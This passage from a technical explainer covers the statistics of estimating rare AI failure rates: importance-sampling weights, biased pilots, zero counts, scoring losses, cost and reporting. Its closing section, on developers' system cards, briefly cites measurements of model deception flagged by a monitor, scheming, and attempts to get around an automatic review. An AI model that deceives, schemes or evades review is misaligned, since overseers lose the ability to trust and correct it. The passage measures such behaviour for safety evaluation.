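Fitting a proposal too closely to the failures can produce heavy tails. In the bell-curve example, the values of x that cause crashes have a mean of 4.23 and a standard deviation of only 0.22. If the tester gives the proposal this standard deviation instead of 1, about 85% of the tests crash, and 1,000 tests will typically give an estimate within a few percent of the truth. By the e^L rule, this proposal is excellent, since e^L is only 1.5.

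The reweighted estimate's variance, however, is infinite. The proposal's probability falls off much faster than the target's, so a crash at x = 5 has 16 times the ideal weight, and one at x = 5.5 has about 67,000 times. Only 0.06% of real crashes are beyond 5.5, so a typical estimate is still accurate. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) also notes that the mean squared error can be infinite while the average absolute error is moderate. The true k for this proposal is about 0.95, but only one or two of 1,000 tests will be far enough out to reveal it.

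Beh and colleagues prove that proposals fitted this way need very few tests to become roughly accurate, even for extremely rare failures. But they conjecture that naive Monte Carlo may converge faster once there are enough tests for it to work too, because its weights have no tail.

The safest remedy is to keep the proposal at least as wide as the target distribution. If the proposal has a standard deviation of 1, the variance is finite and 450 tests give a relative error of 10%, although a typical run with the narrow proposal would reach that precision sooner. Adding draws from normal use, as in a defensive mixture, also limits the weights. Replacing the largest weights with smaller values from the fitted tail makes the estimate more stable but usually biases it downwards, which is the more dangerous direction for a failure rate.

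### Reusing the tests that shaped the proposal

If the tester uses the same tests to choose the proposal and to calculate the estimate, the estimate can be biased even when every weight is correct.

Suppose a tester runs a pilot of 100 tests on a group that fails 1% of the time. If the pilot has no failures, which happens 37% of the time, the tester stops testing that group. Otherwise the tester runs another 900 tests and pools them with the pilot. The group's estimated failure rate is 0 in the first case and close to 1% in the second. Over many repetitions the estimate averages 0.67%, a third too low, because the tester stops after an unluckily low pilot and never runs the tests that would have corrected it.

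The simplest remedy is to leave the pilot out of the estimate and run fresh tests on every group. Here that means discarding 100 of the 1,000 tests. When tuning takes more tests than the final estimate, it would mean discarding most of them. The tester can instead calculate a separate estimate for each round, using that round's proposal, and average the estimates in proportions fixed in advance. As long as each proposal covers every possible failure, each round's estimate is unbiased given the earlier rounds, so the average is also unbiased. But the early rounds may add a lot of noise, because their proposals are usually the worst.

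A sign of this problem is a fresh estimate that differs from the tuning estimate by more than their errors can explain. Reporting whichever estimate has the smaller apparent error introduces the same kind of bias. Suppose a tester in the opening example splits 10,000 tests evenly between the groups. There is a 61% chance of no failures on ordinary inputs, which gives an estimate of about 1.0 in 10,000 with an apparent error of 14%. There is a 30% chance of one ordinary failure, which gives an estimate of about 3.0 in 10,000 with an apparent error of 67%. A tester who repeats the run until the apparent error is below 20% will always report about half the true rate. Fixing the number of tests in advance prevents this and requires no extra tests.

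### Estimates of zero

An estimate of zero is easy to notice but easy to misread. It suggests only that r, the share of the proposal's tests that fail, is small, which may be because the system rarely fails or because the proposal is bad. A proposal built on a poor guess can even make failures rarer than in normal use, and the estimate can then be zero even with enough tests for naive Monte Carlo to have found failures.

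A search can pass the standard checks and still miss failures. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, the Markov chains that never produced the rarest tokens still passed the usual test of whether separate chains agree, because chains that have all missed the failures also agree.

The 3/n bound for a clean run doesn't apply directly to skewed tests, because it limits r instead of mu. If no possible failure can have a weight above W, then mu is at most W × r, and the 95% upper bound on mu is

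3 × W / n

With an even split in the two-group example, the largest weight, W, is 1.98, so the bound is about 6/n. Drawing a tenth of the tests from normal use keeps W to at most 10 and gives a bound of 30/n, ten times as high as naive Monte Carlo's. With 99.9% of tests on unusual inputs, W is 990, and 10,000 clean tests would only bound the failure rate below about 30%. If the tester can't limit the weights, an estimate of zero gives no upper bound.

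### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve and that the sample gives an accurate standard error. With skewed tests, both assumptions can be false. A run that misses the failures with large weights gives an estimate that is too low and a standard error that is too small, so the interval is both centered too low and too narrow.

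In the opening example, the interval is usually about 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000. It contains the true rate of 1.99 in 10,000 only when an ordinary input fails, which happens in about one run in 1,000. Even with an equal split between the groups, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 39% of the time. The clearest warning sign is that an important group has produced few or no failures, so a total of 50 or 100 failures is not reassuring if they all come from one group.

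A more reliable method is to calculate an exact upper limit on each group's failure rate from its number of failures, multiply it by the group's share of use, and add the results. Suppose the even split gives no failures in 5,000 ordinary tests and 50 in 5,000 unusual ones. With 97.5% confidence for each group, ordinary inputs contribute at most 7.3 failures per 10,000 uses and unusual ones at most 1.3. The overall failure rate is therefore below 8.6 in 10,000 with at least 95% confidence. This limit is more than four times the true rate because the tests gave so little information about ordinary inputs, and tightening it takes more ordinary tests. The method also requires groups with known shares of use, which a tester may not have when a model generates the inputs.

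### Settling for a guaranteed upper bound

Arief and colleagues respond to the danger of missed failures by giving up on estimating the failure rate itself. They estimate the probability of a larger set of conditions that is certain to contain every failure, which gives an upper bound. Their method has two stages:

1. Run the simulator on a first batch of conditions, which any search method can supply, and label each result as safe or failed.
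2. Train a neural network to separate the two, then tighten its cut-off until the only conditions it classifies as safe are ones that the safe tests prove to be safe.
3. Find the most likely conditions in each part of the remaining set, and build a proposal with one component centered on each.
4. Draw from this mixture and use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the remaining set.

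The first two steps make up the first stage. The second stage needs no more simulations, because the tester only checks how the network classifies each draw.

The proof of safety in step 2 depends on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. The tester describes each condition with numbers, where higher values are more dangerous, and assumes that raising any value never turns a failure into a pass. If a test with the values 2 and 3 is safe, every condition with a first value of at most 2 and a second of at most 3 must also be safe. Each safe test therefore establishes a box of safe conditions, and the network may classify a condition as safe only if it lies in one of these boxes.

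In the bell-curve example, suppose the most extreme safe test is at x = 3.9. The tester treats everything above 3.9 as a possible crash, which gives an upper bound of 4.8 in 100,000, about 1.5 times the true rate. If the most extreme safe test is at 3.5, the bound is 23 in 100,000, about seven times the true rate. A poor first batch or a weak network loosens the bound but doesn't make it wrong. With many conditions, covering the safe region takes many more boxes. The tester can build a lower bound similarly, from a set that contains only failures, and the gap between the two bounds measures the remaining uncertainty.

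The formal guarantee is that the estimate is unlikely to fall below the true failure rate by more than a chosen fraction. The number of tests needed grows as a power of log(1/mu) instead of in proportion to 1/mu. For this to hold, the tester must know the distribution of the conditions exactly, and its tails must be light, like those of a bell curve. The search in step 3 must also find every part of the remaining set, or the second stage could miss some of it, as an ordinary proposal could. The labels must also be right, because one failure mislabeled as safe could rule out a whole box of real failures.

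Monotonicity is the hardest assumption to justify. If the car also crashed when x was below −4, the bound would leave out half the crashes, because the method treats everything below a safe test as safe. An emergency brake could also violate the assumption. It may trigger when another car cuts in very close but not when that car leaves slightly more room, so the milder situation ends in the crash. For language models, there is no obvious way to order prompts so that every prompt beyond a failing one also fails.

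## Checking, comparing and reporting an estimate

A tester has to compare the estimate with results obtained in other ways, because the weights can't show that a proposal missed a kind of failure. It makes sense to start with the comparisons that take the least work, since finding a problem early saves the work of doing the later ones.

### From the pilot to a brute-force count

The tester runs a pilot, fits the proposal to it and then freezes the proposal. The pilot also shows roughly how much the weighted results vary, so the tester can fix the number of final tests in advance. The estimate comes only from fresh tests.

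The next step is to repeat the whole procedure, including the pilot and the fitting. Repeating only the final sampling shows how much the estimate varies under one proposal, but every repeat has the same gaps in coverage. Ten full repeats have a 95% chance of exposing a problem that affects 26% of runs, but only a 10% chance if it affects 1% of runs. The tester should report the mean of the runs instead of the median, because a skewed estimate may be right on average only when occasional very high runs are included.

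Close agreement between runs is weak evidence of accuracy because the runs can share the same errors. Parulekar and Liu's repeated splitting runs all used one fitted prior and so shared its errors. Differences between those runs made up at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors.

A second estimate from a differently built proposal can reveal such errors. The new proposal might use another search signal or starting model, or the tester might replace importance sampling with splitting. Suppose the two estimates, with their standard errors, are 1.0 ± 0.1 and 2.0 ± 0.4 failures per 10,000 uses. The standard error of the difference is √(0.1² + 0.4²) = 0.41, so the estimates are 2.4 standard errors apart. A gap that large would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

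When two proposals give different estimates, the tester should calculate the weights that the second proposal's failures would have under the first, the same check used for failures found by red teaming. Averaging the estimates would hide the disagreement. Under-coverage usually makes an estimate too low, so the higher estimate is more believable unless it depends on one or two heavily weighted tests. New tests drawn from a mixture of both proposals can then give a better estimate.

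The more the two methods differ, the stronger the evidence when their estimates agree. For example, the two ALE estimates from Reichherzer and colleagues use the same batch, so any gaps in that batch affect both. Two proposals tuned with the same judge can also both reflect that judge's mistakes.

The last check is to run the complete method on related failures that are common enough to count directly, and compare its estimate with the rate found by plain random testing. To get common failures, the tester can loosen the threshold that defines a failure or use an earlier, less safe version of the system. The random testing has to find enough failures to give a precise rate.

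This comparison can expose wrong weights, mismatched sampling settings and software errors. Parulekar and Liu found an error in the public code for quadratic logit decomposition, and correcting it improved the method's results.

### What agreement on common failures leaves open

Suppose a tester loosens the definition of failure until it occurs once in 1,000 uses. In 100,000 random tests there are about 100 such failures, and the skewed estimate agrees with the count to within 10%. Suppose also that the proposal misses one kind of failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses. That kind adds about one failure to the count of 100, too few to notice. But if the tester then estimates the strict failure rate at 1 in 100,000, the true rate is twice as high, because the estimate leaves out the missed kind.

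Parulekar and Liu chose the settings for their splitting method on tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which random sampling can measure with a moderate amount of computation. They then applied the method to tokens as rare as one in a billion. The prior that did best on the more common tokens failed badly on one of the 12 rarer tokens in the hexadecimal test.

Comparing at several failure rates, rather than one, shows whether the error grows as failures become rarer. Logit decomposition overestimates most on the rarest tokens, so testing it only on common ones would make it look more accurate than it is. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, by contrast, the error of estimates from 128 texts stayed stable as events became rarer. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor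 of about 15 of the truth. A stable error is a reason to trust the method on slightly rarer failures of the same type, but it is little evidence of accuracy on failures with a different cause.

### Scoring estimates across many orders of magnitude

Researchers who compare methods usually test them on many kinds of failure, with rates from perhaps 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. They need a loss (a number that measures how bad each estimate is) that works across the whole range.

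Squared error, (estimate − mu)², depends on the size of the true failure rate, mu. A tenfold error on a rate of 1 in 100,000 counts 100 million times as much as the same error on a rate of 1 in a billion, so the average reflects only the most common failures. Dividing by mu² removes this dependence on scale, but a tenfold overestimate then gives a loss of 81, while a tenfold underestimate gives only 0.81 and an estimate of zero gives 1.

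Log error is the absolute value of log₁₀(estimate/mu). A tenfold overestimate or underestimate gives an error of 1, whatever the true rate. But log error isn't a proper scoring rule, which is a loss that is lowest on average when the tester reports their honest expected probability. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The overall chance of failure is then about 5 in 100,000, but the report with the lowest average *squared* log error is 1 in 100,000, five times lower.

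Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss, which is a proper scoring rule and depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate:

loss = mu/estimate − ln(mu/estimate) − 1

For a tenfold underestimate, the ratio is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. For a tenfold overestimate, the ratio is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. The loss is therefore 4.8 times as large for the underestimate, and it is infinite for an estimate of zero.

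Parulekar and Liu generalized this into the shifted-power loss, which lets the researcher choose how much worse an underestimate is:

loss = mu^(α−2) × ∫ (t − mu) / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from mu to the estimate

The integral adds up the penalty for moving from the true rate, mu, to the estimate. Each step adds a larger penalty near zero, and a larger α makes that increase steeper. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. If ε is 0, α = 0 gives half the squared error divided by mu², and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. With ε still 0 and α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give the same loss, which simplifies to 2 × (√r + 1/√r − 2), where r is the estimate divided by mu. For a tenfold error either way, this is 2 × (3.16 + 0.32 − 2) = 2.96.

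| Loss | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error divided by mu² | 0.81 | 81 | 1 |
| Log error | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 6.70 | 1.40 | Infinite |
| Shifted-power, α = 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | Finite, set by ε |
| Shifted-power, α = 3 | 40.5 | 0.405 | Finite, set by ε |

The penalty for estimating zero depends heavily on ε. With the value Parulekar and Liu use at α = 1.5, the loss for an estimate of zero is about 30 when the true rate is 1 in a billion and about 3,400 when it is 1 in 100,000. The scores of methods that often return zero therefore partly reflect the choice of ε. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, those methods' losses changed greatly, but splitting still had the lowest loss at α = 1.5 on the one-layer and four-layer models.

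### Scoring repeated runs

Iterative Unalignment instead scores how reliably one run estimates one rate. It repeats the estimate many times, calculates the log error of each run, and reports the 95th percentile, the level that 95% of runs don't exceed. A method that is always off by a factor of ten, in either direction, scores 1. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method that returns zero in more than 5% of runs gets an infinite score.

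They chose this measure because the average squared relative error can make a bad method look good. An underestimate has a squared relative error of at most 1, while an estimate 100 times too high has one of 9,801. In a few hundred runs, the average depends on whether one such overestimate occurs. In one of their tests, the estimates for a token with a rate of about one in 10 billion were the worst of all, widely scattered and mostly too low, yet that token showed the largest improvement over naive Monte Carlo by squared relative error.

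The 95th percentile has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the worst 5% of runs. A proposal scores only 0.3 even if it gives half the true rate in 999 runs out of 1,000 and a rate 500 times too high in the remaining run.

### A correction that needs the answers

Because the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, Wu and Hilton replace each estimate x with a × xᶜ + b before scoring it. A positive b raises the zeros to a small positive rate, while a and c stretch or shrink the nonzero estimates. They choose a, b and c to minimize the loss, which depends on the true rates. To correct the estimate for one token, they fit these numbers to the other tokens with the same method, model and prompt distribution. They therefore don't use the token's own true rate, but they still need the true rates of up to 255 other tokens.

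Fitting the correction to the true failure rates is a reasonable way to measure how much information a method's estimates contain, but a tester who knew those rates would hardly need the method. A tester could instead fit the correction to failures that are common enough to count directly, but would then be assuming that the same curve holds for rarer ones. The shifted-power loss also uses the true rates, but only to score the estimates, not to change them.

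### How the cost of underestimation changes the ranking

Suppose method A's estimates are always ten times the true value, while method B's are exactly right for half the failures and a tenth of the true value for the rest. B is better with α = 1.5, where its average loss is 1.48 and A's is 2.96, but A is better with the Itakura–Saito loss, where its average is 1.40 and B's is 3.35.

Parulekar and Liu found the same reversal when they compared splitting with logit decomposition. With α = 1.5, splitting had the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and prompt type. With α = 2, logit decomposition, which tends to overestimate, had the lower loss in all 24.

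The averages depend heavily on a few cases. On the two-layer model with α = 2, hexadecimal prompts accounted for about 90% of each method's total loss, so the average for that model mostly compares the methods on one kind of prompt. Parulekar and Liu also offer a setting that gives rarer failures more weight, but the true rates of those failures are the least certain. When they removed tokens that occurred fewer than 50 times in the reference sample, splitting no longer consistently performed best at α = 1.5, although it still did when rarer failures were given more weight.

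Before seeing the results, researchers should therefore decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. A tenfold underestimate is as bad as a tenfold overestimate at α = 1.5, about five times worse at α = 2, and 100 times worse at α = 3. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing ordinary products and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. For someone using a single estimate, a separate upper bound is a clearer safeguard than a method that errs high by an unknown amount.

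### Counting the whole cost

A method that needs few tests can still take a lot of computing time. The Iterative Unalignment paper reports the reduction in final tests separately from the reduction in total computing time, which includes training. One of its events, three common words appearing in order, occurs about once in 390 texts. For this event, the method needed 12 times fewer texts than naive Monte Carlo but about 59 times as much computing time. For a similar event that occurs once in 33,000 texts, it needed 388 times fewer texts but only 1.4 times less computing time.

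A fair total of the work behind an estimate includes the pilot, the training, any proposals the tester tried and abandoned, the final tests, and the labels at every stage. Comparisons between methods also depend on whether that work is measured in time or arithmetic. Splitting on a language model's activations takes 300 to 400 times as long as logit decomposition but 800 to 1,000 times as much arithmetic.

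For ten-token texts on GPT-2, one Iterative Unalignment estimate uses about 68,000 texts for training and 350 for the estimate itself. Naive Monte Carlo needs 3/mu texts, so the two methods use the same number of texts at a break-even rate mu of 1 in 23,000.

Making many estimates can raise or lower the break-even rate. Suppose the tester measures the same failure in ten successive versions of a model, and the versions are similar enough to share one proposal. Each estimate then takes 6,800 + 350 texts, and the break-even rate is about 1 in 2,400. But if the tester wants the rates of 100 failures in one model, naive Monte Carlo can count all of them in the same texts, while Iterative Unalignment has to train 100 proposals.

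| Task | Naive Monte Carlo is cheaper for rates above |
|---|---|
| One failure in one model | 1 in 23,000 |
| One failure in ten versions, with a shared proposal | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100 failures in one model | 1 in 2.3 million |
| One failure in one model, with each label costing as much as 100 texts | 1 in 13,000 |

The last row includes the cost of checking all 38,400 training texts for the failure, which the published algorithm does so that it can monitor the weights of the failures. In the experiments, a program did this at almost no cost. If people had to do it, the training labels would cost far more than the training itself. Even with expensive labels, the skewed method has a slight advantage, because naive Monte Carlo needs a label for every text.

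### What a sound report contains

A reader can judge an estimate only if the report shows how the tester got it. The table gives the necessary information for the earlier example in which a tester split 10,000 tests evenly between ordinary and unusual inputs. The details of the system and its judge are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target distribution | All requests logged in March, each counted once; 99% ordinary, 1% unusual |
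| Failure and judge | A reply with a dangerous dose; the judge catches 90% of these, and doctors confirmed every flag |
| Proposal | Half ordinary and half unusual requests, fixed in advance |
| Tests and confirmed failures | Ordinary: 5,000 tests, 0 failures. Unusual: 5,000 tests, 50 failures |
| Largest weights | 0.02 among the failures; 1.98 for any possible failure |
| Interval method | An exact 97.5% upper limit for each group, multiplied by its share of use and added |
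| Estimate | 1.1 in 10,000, after dividing by 0.9 for missed failures |
| 95% upper bound | 9.6 in 10,000, after the same correction |

If the report gave only the estimate and the usual confidence interval, it would show a range of about 0.8 to 1.4 in 10,000 but not how uncertain the failure rate on ordinary requests is. The upper bound shows that uncertainty, and so does the largest possible weight, because a single confirmed failure on an ordinary request would have tripled the estimate. Both corrected figures treat the 90% as exact. If the 90% came from a small sample, the bound should be calculated with the lowest plausible value instead.

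When a model generates the inputs or the answers, the tester often can't divide them into groups with known shares or limit the weights. One solution is to run a separate set of random tests and report both results. For example, a report could give an estimate of one in a million from the skewed tests beside an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 from 100,000 random tests without a failure. The gap shows how much the lower figure depends on the proposal having covered every kind of failure. The report should also include the results of the second proposal and the brute-force comparison, especially if they disagree with the main estimate. If the tester publishes each input's result and its probability under the proposal, others can reweight the tests for a different target distribution.

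### Rare and zero counts in developers' reports

Developers publish system cards, documents that describe a model and its safety tests. Reichherzer and colleagues cite two of OpenAI's cards and a related study as examples of measuring rare failures by counting them directly.

The system card for o1, a model from 2024, describes an automatic monitor for deception that flagged 0.17% of the responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. That is about 170 flags, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.14% to 0.20%. The interval is for the rate of flags on synthetic prompts, not the rate of deception in normal use. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 honest responses, about 100 of the 170 flags would be false.

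The 2025 study looked for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. It found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the misgrading rate is about 1 in 930. A model that misgraded once in 10,000 runs on average would still show no misgrading in 2,800 runs about three times in four.

The third example comes from the card for GPT-6 Astra, published in 2026. Reichherzer and colleagues report that the card lists a share of 0.0% and no attempts by the model to get around "auto-review". The statement that there were no attempts is more informative than the percentage, because any share below 1 in 2,000 rounds to 0.0%. They quote the figure without the number of samples, which a reader needs to calculate an upper bound on the rate. Zero failures in 1,000 samples would put the rate below 0.3%, while zero in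 100,000 would put it below 0.003%.
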